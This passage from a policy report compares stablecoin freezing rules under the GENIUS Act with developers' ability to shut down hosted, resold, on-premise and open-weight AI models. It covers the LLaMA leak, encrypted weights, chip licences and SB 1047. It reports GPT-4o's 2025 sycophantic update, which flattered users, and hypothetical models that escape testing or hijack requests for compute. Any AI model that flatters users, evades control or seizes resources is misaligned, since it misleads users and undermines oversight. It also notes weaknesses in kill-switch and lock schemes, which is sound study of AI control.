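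The regulators' power to examine issuers may produce better evidence. Examiners must assess technological risks and the issuer's systems for controlling them, so they could ask for a demonstration on a test address. A federally supervised issuer that materially violates the Act can owe up to $100,000 for each day the violation continues, and a further $100,000 a day if the violation is knowing. The regulator can also order the issuer to correct the problem or, if it finds a wilful or reckless violation, bar the issuer from issuing more stablecoins. Such a bar would leave existing tokens in circulation, and an issuer that could not freeze them before would still be unable to do so.

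### Foreign issuers and the exchanges that sell their tokens

US regulators have less influence over foreign stablecoin issuers, so the Act imposes the condition through businesses in the American market. An exchange may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless that company has the technology to comply with lawful orders and does comply. To enter the market by the ordinary route, a foreign issuer must also come from a country with comparable regulation, register with the OCC, hold reserves in the United States and accept US jurisdiction.

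If a foreign issuer breaks the rule on lawful orders, the Treasury may designate it as noncompliant and notify it in writing. If the issuer does not then comply within 30 days, the Treasury must publish its finding and prohibit exchanges and similar businesses from handling trades in the token in the United States. The prohibition takes effect 30 days later. An exchange that knowingly ignores it can owe up to $100,000 per violation per day, and an issuer that knowingly keeps offering the token can owe up to $1 million. The issuer can challenge the finding in the federal appeals court in Washington.

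Under this procedure, the Treasury can grant a waiver or licence if the issuer is taking "tangible steps" to remedy its failure to obey, or if stopping the trade would harm the US financial system. The first ground would help an issuer that could not carry out an order at first but was rebuilding its contract. The second might give a widely used stablecoin a better chance of an exemption than a small one, although an inability to freeze the widely used one would matter more.

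Cutting off the exchanges does not disable the token, which holders can still send directly to one another. But they lose the easiest way to turn it into dollars, and the issuer loses American customers. This kind of pressure depends on intermediaries that the government can identify and fine.

### The rules of 2026

Congress left much of the detail to regulators, who were supposed to finish by July 2026. The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026) reported that they missed the deadline. The OCC issued its final rule on 21 October, and it takes effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the Act. As of 5 November, the Federal Reserve and the federal regulators of deposit insurance and credit unions had only proposed their rules, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

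The OCC's rule covers areas including reserves, redemption, capital and licensing. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules, a gap that National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026) calls significant. To fill it, the OCC (2026) has proposed adding a paragraph that refers to the Treasury's requirements. FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, and OFAC proposed those requirements in April, and they would take effect 12 months after the Treasury finalises them. The statutory condition will therefore apply before the detailed rules do. Even if the Treasury had finalised them in December 2026, issuers would have had until December 2027 to comply.

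FinCEN and OFAC's proposal mostly repeats the Act's language on lawful orders, but it makes clear that the duty is continuous. An issuer could not launch its token with a freezing function and then let the function deteriorate or switch it off. The proposal does not prescribe a technology, because FinCEN wants issuers to be free to choose their methods and adopt new ones. Its discussion of lawful orders does not mention drills or technical inspections, whereas European trading firms must stress-test their kill functions every year.

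Issuers would need a written anti-money-laundering programme, approved by the board or senior management and available to FinCEN on request, and a sanctions programme with five core elements taken from OFAC's earlier guidance (National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026)). The programme documents can show who is responsible for acting on an order, but they are weaker evidence that the contract will do what the issuer expects.

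How far the duties should extend was more contentious. FinCEN distinguishes the primary market, where an issuer deals directly with a customer, from the secondary market, where other people trade the tokens and the issuer takes part only through its smart contract. Some commenters on an earlier Treasury notice wanted different obligations for the two markets. One argument for this is that issuers often cannot tell who is behind a transfer between strangers. But most issuers have only a few direct customers, generally large institutions, and FinCEN believes that most illicit activity takes place on the secondary market, where a freezing duty confined to direct customers would not apply. The vast majority of lawful orders already relate to the secondary market.

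FinCEN would require issuers to be able to freeze tokens anywhere on the secondary market when the law requires it. Issuers would not have to monitor that market for suspicious transfers and report them, because this would mean watching transactions worldwide and might produce many reports with little useful information. They would also have no duty to block a transfer unless a law obliged them to. The OCC's final rule makes a similar distinction for other purposes. Under that rule, a person who buys a stablecoin from a third-party distributor is a "holder" and becomes the issuer's customer only by dealing with the issuer directly.

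FinCEN offers no exemption for orders that an issuer considers infeasible. It would require issuers to comply with every term of a lawful order, including any deadline, and would expect them to adapt their procedures as new kinds of terms appear. This works well for most requests, but an order to freeze only some of the tokens at an address could be a problem. Suppose a thief sends 1,000 stolen tokens to an address that already holds 9,000 that were not stolen, and a court orders the issuer to freeze only the stolen ones. If the contract can freeze only whole addresses, the issuer must either freeze 9,000 tokens that the order does not cover or fail to carry it out. Read literally, the Act would put the issuer in breach for lacking a capability that it may have had no reason to build. A regulator would probably give the issuer time to adapt, but neither the capability clause nor FinCEN's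 explanation of it guarantees that time.

### Control as an assumption and control as a condition

The sanctions duty to block property applies only when somebody controls the property. It therefore does not cover Tornado Cash's pools, which nobody controls, and under *Van Loon* it does not matter that the developers gave up control deliberately. The GENIUS Act makes the capability to freeze tokens a condition of issuing them, so an issuer that gave up control in the same way would be breaking the law from the first token it issued.

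The condition also brings any dispute forward, because a regulator can ask about the freezing function while the company is still seeking approval. At that stage the company has no holders to protect and can redesign the token cheaply. It has a strong reason to cooperate, since it cannot start business without permission.

Lawful American payment stablecoins will not suit people who want money that no company or government can freeze, including dissidents whose own government might pressure an issuer. The issuer's special key is also a security risk, since a thief who stole it might be able to freeze other people's tokens or create new ones. The Act limits government orders by requiring them to be specific and open to review, but this does not remove the danger of theft.

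The condition works best when a product depends on an identifiable company. A stablecoin is worth a dollar largely because its issuer keeps reserves and promises to redeem it. If the issuer disappeared and left only the code, the token would be much less useful. Tornado Cash's pools needed no such promise and kept working without their developers, as a downloaded AI model can. In the GENIUS Act, Congress regulated only tokens that have an issuer, though it could have banned the release of immutable mixing software.

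## What a developer can still switch off once a model is hosted, licensed or released

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off access to it, much as a stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens, because every request passes through systems the developer controls. A developer that publishes its weights cannot disable the copies others have downloaded, which puts it closer to the people behind Tornado Cash, who could not shut down its core smart contracts. Many commercial arrangements fall between these two cases.

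### From request to answer

Suppose a developer sells access to a model called Heron through its own API. A customer opens an account and receives a key, a secret string of characters that the customer's software attaches to each request. The request goes to the developer's gateway, a server that checks the key, enforces limits on use and may screen the text for forbidden content. The gateway passes the request to a particular version of Heron, whose weights are stored in the memory of chips on another server. That server runs inference and returns the answer through the gateway. Both servers are in a data centre.

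The developer can intervene at each point. It can cancel a key to stop one of the customer's applications, or close the account to stop them all. At the gateway, it can slow down a suspicious customer's requests, refuse requests from one country or switch off web browsing for everyone. It can send requests to an older version of Heron or unload the weights from the servers. It can also have the data centre cut the power, though this stops anything else running on those machines.

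Feldgoise and colleagues call these points intervention levels, and whoever has technical control at a level is its intervention owner. The developer controls the account, the key and the gateway, but a cloud company may control the servers, and a network operator can block traffic to an internet address without involving either of them. The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest responding to a criminal who uses a commercial model by filtering the criminal's internet address, restricting API access, blocking the software that connects the model to its tools or disconnecting chips. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped from a closed test environment without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once and coordination among more parties.

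A developer can cut off particular users only if it can identify them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But according to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so when the US government barred foreigners from two of its models in June 2026, it took both offline for everyone.

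### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a ChatGPT update. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and paying users were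 due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI took a day to complete the rollback because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It could probably have shut GPT-4o down faster, but that would have left users without the model. The rollback also depended on having an earlier version ready to run, so a developer cannot roll back if it has deleted its old versions or if its first release is the dangerous one.

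OpenAI took longer to recognise the problem than to make the first fix. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on favourable results from its other tests and a small user trial. This is the company's own account, and it had strong commercial reasons to act. The episode shows that a large host can replace a model worldwide in about a day, but it gives little evidence of how fast the same company would obey an order it opposed.

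### The same model through four channels

Suppose the developer now also lets a cloud company resell Heron, a hospital group run it in its own data centre, and anyone download the weights. The developer then learns that Heron is unusually good at helping intruders break into computer networks, and decides to stop the model everywhere.

A developer can use all the controls described above on its own API, but it may have to ask a reseller to disable a model that the reseller hosts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock, keeps a separate account for each developer's models in each region where it offers the service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS owns and operates these accounts, copies the developer's software into them and gives the developer no access. This keeps the developer away from customers' data, but it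 also means that AWS has to carry out any shutdown on Bedrock. A customer's administrators can block a model for their staff, as AWS explains in a blog post on access policies.

The developer may also be unable to tell the reseller whom to cut off. Some models on Bedrock require customers to let AWS share their usage data with the developer. In other cases, AWS may keep the data to detect abuse without sharing it with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The developer of Heron might then know that someone was misusing its model through the reseller but be unable to identify them.

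When the model runs in the hospital group's data centre, the customer controls the off switch. Anthropic described a similar position in April 2026, in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk. The government argued that the company could control how the military used Claude. Anthropic replied that it has no access to the model, and no "kill switch", once the Defense Department deploys it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic*).

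Anthropic's statement that it was technically unable to interfere counted in its favour here, because the customer feared interference from its supplier. A regulator enforcing a shutdown duty would treat the same statement as an admission that the company could not comply. Developers will therefore face customers, especially armies and foreign governments, who want contracts that leave the developer unable to stop the model. Anthropic also made its statement in litigation, where it had an interest in presenting its control as limited.

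At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch and asked about the model's unpredictability. He pointed out that the military would need a very different model within three months, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. A developer that cannot control an installed copy can still withhold the next version, but withholding it is far too slow for an emergency.

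Leaving shutdown to the customer works only if the customer can do it. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Kiteworks sells security products and benefits from alarming figures, but there is a precedent for the problem in Knight Capital, which had no procedure for halting its own router.

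The fourth channel, in which users download a model and run it on their own computers, gives the developer the least control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of such models.

The table below sets out the four cases, using "recall" in its EU sense.

| Channel | Who can disable the model | Who can revoke a user's access | Who can recall it | What an outsider could check |
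|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer, or the cloud company that runs its servers | The developer | Users hold no copies, so disabling the model is enough | Test requests, server records, signed statements from the hardware |
| Cloud reseller | The reseller, at the developer's request or on its own initiative | The reseller, and the customer's administrators for their own staff | The reseller, by unloading and deleting its copies | Test requests in every region, the reseller's records |
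| Customer's own data centre | The customer, and the developer only if it built in a remote control | The customer | The customer, if a contract or order requires it | A site inspection, the customer's records, signed statements from the hardware |
| Downloadable weights | Each holder for its own copy, including companies that host the model for others | Hosting companies for their own customers, and nobody for people who run the model themselves | Nobody for all copies | Whether download pages and commercial hosts still offer the model |

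Some of this evidence is weak. An inspector who sends Heron a test request and receives an error message knows that one way of accessing the model is closed, but it could still be answering other users. Server records are stronger evidence, though the company being inspected usually produces them.

Attestation is a stronger kind of evidence, in which a chip signs a statement of what software it started. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how an outsider can compare the statement with a list of trusted software and check the signature using the chipmaker's public key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends this to a model's weights. The system computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, and includes it in the signed record of each answer. An inspector can then confirm which model produced the answer.

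Both designs prove that a particular machine ran particular software. Verifying a shutdown requires proof that no machine is still running the model, so the inspector also needs a complete list of the machines. The developer and the reseller have such lists for their own data centres, but nobody has one for weights that the public has downloaded.

### Why published copies cannot be called back

A file of weights has no connection to the company that produced it, and other people write the programs that run it. Anyone who has the file can copy it without telling anyone, so even a perfect record of downloads from the official page would miss every copy made from those downloads.

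As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, users can also train a downloaded model for a new purpose, combine it with other models, alter its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines and pass on the result, all without the developer's knowledge. A search for exact copies of the original file would miss these variants.

Researchers can sometimes work out which model a variant came from, or mark the weights so that they can recognise later versions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that people can defeat both methods with some effort, though the methods make anonymous misuse harder. Even when the methods work, they only identify the model, so someone still has to find the machine running it and persuade or compel its owner to turn it off.

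Meta faced this problem in 2023 with a model it had not meant to publish. On 24 February it offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server from which Meta could have the file removed. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing software and models.

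Meta sent copyright takedown requests. In March Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about a repository, or project folder, and claimed that all or most of the copies other users had made of it were equally infringing. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. These steps made LLaMA harder to find on the best-known sites but did not affect anyone who already had it.

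In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that its LLaMA model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". They also thought the company had done minimal vetting of researchers, according to Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). If they were right, Meta was partly responsible for its inability to recall LLaMA, even though somebody else leaked it. Meta had sent complete copies to people outside the company, any of whom could end its control by leaking the model.

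### Ending a licence and removing the files

Many developers who publish weights attach conditions to their use. Meta's current Llama licence lets the company terminate the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. A careful business would probably comply to avoid a lawsuit. But the clause does not make the file stop working, and it gives Meta no right to terminate merely because a model has turned out to be dangerous, so a hospital that has followed every term may keep using the model.

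Other licences give the developer even less power. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, places no limits on the purpose of use and grants its copyright permission irrevocably, so a developer that chose it for Heron could not later require law-abiding users to stop. Alibaba's Qwen models, which mostly use Apache 2.0, account for 19.2 per cent of the models covered in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Another 17.8 per cent, including Llama and some DeepSeek models, have custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and 3.4 per cent are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

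Users who want to hide what they do with a model may ignore its licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions the allegation that Meta's models were used for military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence, and concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once a model is published.

Removing a model's files from a hosting site stops new downloads from that site, but it doesn't disable copies that people have already downloaded or remove copies from other sites. The removal may also be temporary. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, if a user contests a copyright notice, GitHub restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has gone to court. A developer that has permitted everyone to share its model will probably have no copyright complaint against those who do. Meta could request takedowns in 2023 because it had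 not given the public that permission.

An authority can still give orders to the large commercial hosts. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models the main remaining points of control after release. They can check who their customers are and watch for misuse. An order to them might stop most ordinary use of Heron, but the intruders who prompted the order would have among the strongest reasons to keep a private copy.

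### Weights that need a key

Several research groups have tried to let people run a model on their own machines while the developer keeps the power to stop it. The most developed approach encrypts the weights and decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

The hospital group could run Heron from encrypted weights delivered by the developer. When the hospital's server starts, its chips sign a statement of the software they are running, and the developer's system checks the statement before sending a decryption key that works only inside the protected area. To stop the model later, the developer refuses to send the key again. The refusal affects a server only when it next needs the key, so a server that runs for a year without restarting could keep using Heron for a year. To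 shut the model down reliably, the developer would need keys that expire every day or every hour.

Encryption slows inference only slightly when the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without encryption on a machine with eight of Nvidia's recent B200 chips. For a model of 229 billion parameters, encryption reduced the number of answers produced in a given time by about 1.5 per cent on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight. The loss was 30 to 40 per cent with poorly configured software, and 10 to 13 per cent in training. On Nvidia's older H100 chips, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank as the workload grew.

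These figures measure speed, not the security of the chips. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, assumed the protection works and did not test it. They also did not measure how long attestation takes, which would matter if a server had to repeat it every hour. The customer has the hardware in its own building, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current AI chips can protect their private keys from physical attack. The method may be good enough for a hospital that would be liable for breaking its contract, but an anonymous downloader has no such reason to leave the protection alone.

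Other designs are for phones and similar devices. In *Amulet* (2025), a device downloads an encrypted model and receives the key after attestation. The device's protected area then disguises the weights so that a faster but untrusted graphics chip can do most of the calculation. *Tessera* (2026) gives each chip a private key that software cannot read and encrypts the model's key for that chip alone. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying the licence to the hardware in a similar way, so that a user could not move a licensed model to another device. These designs mainly protect the developer's property, but a developer that ties each copy to a known device at least has a list of the copies.

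A different line of research changes the weights themselves, so that the model works poorly without authorisation on any hardware. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines an ideal version. The user sends the owner a code derived from the request *x*, and the owner uses a secret key to compute and return a permission *p* that is valid only for that request. The locked model's answer must differ from the original model's by no more than a small amount, ε(utility), with a valid permission, and by more than a larger amount, ε(robust), without one. The locked model may need at most 1 + ε(overhead) times as much computation as the original. The owner would disable every copy of such a model by no longer issuing permissions.

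Nobody has built a model that can be released and still reliably work only with its owner's authorisation. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They also show that each authorised answer gives away some information, so an owner who wants a given level of security must cap the number of answers. A secure version is possible in theory if indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of program scrambling, can be applied to the model. Their practical version relies on hidden fingerprints in the model and financial penalties, and they describe its protection as "next-day security". Catching misuse the next day is soon enough for a company collecting licence fees, but too late for an authority trying to stop an attack on a hospital.

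More recent work has not closed this gap. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses a small set of a model's most important weights as its access key, so the file is of little use without them, and the owner can update the model by changing only the key. But the paper leaves key revocation and the extension to large language models for future research. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) sets formal security tests for altered weights and applies them to TaylorMLP, a scheme that deliberately makes unauthorised inference up to eight times slower. The protection did not hold, and even if it had, it would have slowed the model without disabling it.

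### Chips that need a renewed licence

When a model's weights cannot be locked, it might still be possible to restrict the chips that run it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip receives a digital licence for a fixed amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another.

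*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into every AI chip. Each circuit controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and counts how many more operations it will allow. The count is zero when the chip is switched on. The circuit generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence valid only for that number, and the circuit verifies the signature and raises the count. Each operation reduces the count by one, and at zero the circuit blocks its part of the chip.

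Petrie chose a licence that expires, since no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. He designed the system mainly to resist a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock large numbers of chips. Resisting attacks by governments is a more ambitious goal. The design exists only on paper and has not been tested against either kind of attack.

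The licensing system would create its own risks. Someone who stole the issuer's signing keys could approve unlimited use, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently stop all the chips. Petrie suggests dividing control of the keys among several parties and keeping backups in different places. Licences should also last for days, so that a network failure does not stop lawful users. But a dangerous system could then run for days after the issuer decided to stop it.

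It may be possible to add licences to existing chips by updating their built-in software, even on machines that receive each renewal on a physical drive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this very unlikely to be secure against governments, though cameras and other ways of detecting tampering could help where inspectors have access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that authorities could apply to whole data centres.

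A chip licence is a poor substitute for a developer's shutdown capability because it stops the chip rather than the model. If the hospital group ran Heron and a tumour-detection program on the same processors, withholding the licence would stop both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, but someone would have to define them in advance. Older chips and ordinary computers would still work without a licence, and many ordinary computers can run smaller models. The licence issuer, probably a government or a group of governments, would also hold the power to stop the chips.

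Some critics object to that concentration of power. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argues that hardware controls would make American chips more expensive and make customers fear that Washington could shut down their computers. It adds that American officials would be outraged if a foreign government did the same to products used in the United States. Sharing the signing keys among several countries would reduce the risk of a unilateral shutdown, but those countries would then have to agree on a shutdown in an emergency.

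### Locking the weights or deciding before publication

People who value open models have a more basic objection to all these locks, which is that a model loses much of the benefit of open weights if it needs the developer's permission for every request. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists benefits including private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing, reproducible research and less dependence on a few companies. With such locks, a researcher studying the developer's mistakes would need the developer's cooperation, and if the company went bankrupt, its models might stop working everywhere.

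Cheng and colleagues believe a lock can preserve part of the benefit. Hospitals, for example, could analyse patients' records on their own computers without sending them to an outside company. That answers the privacy concern but does not make users independent, since the purpose of the lock is to let the owner refuse them use of the model.

Maldonado instead argues that, because a power to switch models off applies fully only to hosted ones, any requirement to evaluate open-weight models should take effect before publication. The developer would not have to promise an ability it is about to lose, and models that passed could be released without locks. The drawback is that the decision has to be right the first time, whereas an evaluator who misses a danger in a hosted model can correct the mistake later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

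Such a rule need not apply to every model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes keeping weaker models open and withholding only the weights of the most capable tier. *Beyond the Binary* also says open access will probably remain appropriate for most systems. For the most advanced ones, it suggests either letting only verified researchers download the weights or letting them work with the model in an environment where they never receive the weights. The second option looks much safer, because Meta limited LLaMA downloads to approved researchers and lost control of the weights within about a week.

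A rule on publication also has a geographical limit. If a foreign developer has already published a model as capable as Heron, blocking the release of Heron's weights does not protect anyone from that model. Maldonado makes this point about hosted models, and would require the government to show that a dangerous capability is not already available elsewhere before it restricts an American model. The same test could apply before publication, but a government that refused to restrict any model with a foreign equivalent would let the least cautious developer set the standard. SB 1047 dealt with the problem more narrowly, by applying its shutdown duty only to copies the developer still controlled.

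## The first shutdown proposals for AI, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for restricting or withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They wrote it for hosted models such as GPT-4 and Claude because they considered most of their measures unenforceable once a developer has published the weights. California's legislature later limited its own shutdown proposal, in SB 1047, to models under the developer's control.

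### From user limits to full removal

The plan is based on the view that testing before release will miss some dangers. Months after a developer tests a model, users may find a new way to extend it, for instance by connecting it to other software. The developer therefore needs ways to restrict a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues call these deployment corrections.

The mildest corrections apply to particular users. A developer can block suspicious accounts, or keep a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. It can cap how many requests the model accepts in an hour. Other corrections reduce what the model can do by filtering dangerous answers, reducing how much text it can take into account or stopping it from setting its own sub-goals. The developer can forbid risky uses, or cut the model's connection to web browsers and other tools.

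Shutdown is the most severe correction, and it also varies in severity. The developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy the model and its associated data. It can also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve.

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. OpenAI took a milder step of this kind in 2025, when it returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

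### What a developer has to prepare

Most of the work comes before an incident, when the developer has to decide which events would trigger a restriction, write a response plan, train the people who would carry it out and settle who may act. Knight Capital's technology staff had no such guidance in 2012. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this preparation with an invented incident in which a model hijacks other users' requests to obtain more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, but the rest keep getting strange answers. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the night security team consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

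Some decisions may have to be automatic, since blocking a pathogen design is useless after the user has received it. For other decisions, O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop the line. Giving many people this power makes a necessary stop more likely but also raises the risk of a needless one.

The paper also recommends preparing customers through their contracts, which should allow the developer to restrict the model and require customers in sensitive fields to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service should make an exception for emergencies, or the developer will come under pressure to restore a dangerous model. If a business partner holds the model's weights, its contract should require it to carry out the developer's restrictions.

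The paper draws much of this from cybersecurity and other industries, and does not test it at an AI company. It is more useful as a list of things to prepare than as evidence of how quickly a company could act.

### Why firms hesitate

A company that withdraws a model may break its customers' products and lose those customers to a competitor. It may also have to pay compensation if its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw the model. The harm to customers is itself a reason for caution, because in some industries people could die if a model suddenly stopped working.

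Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to build on it. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

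Competition further discourages firms from withdrawing a dangerous model. A cautious firm bears the cost of withdrawal and loses customers to a less cautious one, and an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability may appear soon afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest compensating customers, agreeing on industry-wide rules, and perhaps pooling losses as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. They also think policymakers should explore whether the law could require developers of high-risk models to keep control over access. Such a requirement would go further than SB 1047, which did not forbid developers from giving up control.

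### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and set out what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the text.

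The commitments contain no explicit promise to withdraw a model already in use, or to keep the means of doing so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio read them more broadly. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, he welcomed a commitment to "halt" models that present extreme risks until the companies can make them safe. His reading has some support, since the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue deploying it only if the remaining risk stayed below the threshold. For a hosted model, that could mean taking it offline. But Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi also signed, and because both publish model weights, they could not have kept a promise to disable every copy of a dangerous model, though they could stop offering it.

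Many companies later published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development and deployment in the frameworks it examined. These conditions are useful commitments, but they do not show that a company has tested its ability to halt.

### SB 1047 and the changing meaning of "full shutdown"

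California's SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In its final form, it applied mainly to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost of over $100 million.

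The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) would have required a developer to implement the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training such a model. A capability condition would have applied only at release. The meaning of "full shutdown" changed across three versions of the bill.

| Version | What had to stop | Which models the duty covered |
|---|---|---|
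| 8 April | All copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Covered models, unless the developer could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities |
| 5 June | All copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, except where access came through a standard, non-negotiated licence | Covered models, unless the developer could give reasonable assurance that they had no hazardous capabilities |
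| Final text | Training, and all copies and derivatives "controlled by" the developer | All covered models |

The April wording worried open-weight developers because "a person" could mean anyone. On that reading, a company that planned to publish its weights needed a way to shut down copies on strangers' computers before it could start training. This was impossible because nobody can recall a downloaded file. The company could avoid the duty only by concluding that its model was safe, which would be hardest for the most capable models.

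Wiener amended the bill in June to address industry groups' concerns, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The June version specified whose computers the shutdown duty covered and excluded models obtained under a licence that was not granted selectively or negotiated separately. Open-weight licences usually fit that description. But the exception was badly drafted, because many customers of hosted models also accept standard terms. If those terms counted as a licence, the exception might have excused a developer from shutting down a model on its own servers.

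The final wording avoided that problem by limiting the duty to models and derivatives in the developer's control. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the duty the same way. A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy that someone had retrained to a limited extent or a copy combined with other software. If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model in the previous section, ran a version adapted for lawyers on its own servers, a full shutdown had to include that version, but the developer had no duty to shut down a copy that a law firm had downloaded and adapted in its own office.

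The final text did not define "controlled", so it was unclear whether the term covered some copies held by other organisations. For example, a cloud company that resells Heron may hold copies that the developer cannot reach. A court might still have found that the developer controlled those copies if its contract let it order the reseller to stop. That would have been harder to argue for a copy in a hospital's own data centre.

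The duty came to cover more models, though fewer copies of them. Earlier versions exempted developers who determined that their model lacked hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing this exemption, and the final text required a shutdown capability for every covered model.

### Arguments over the clause

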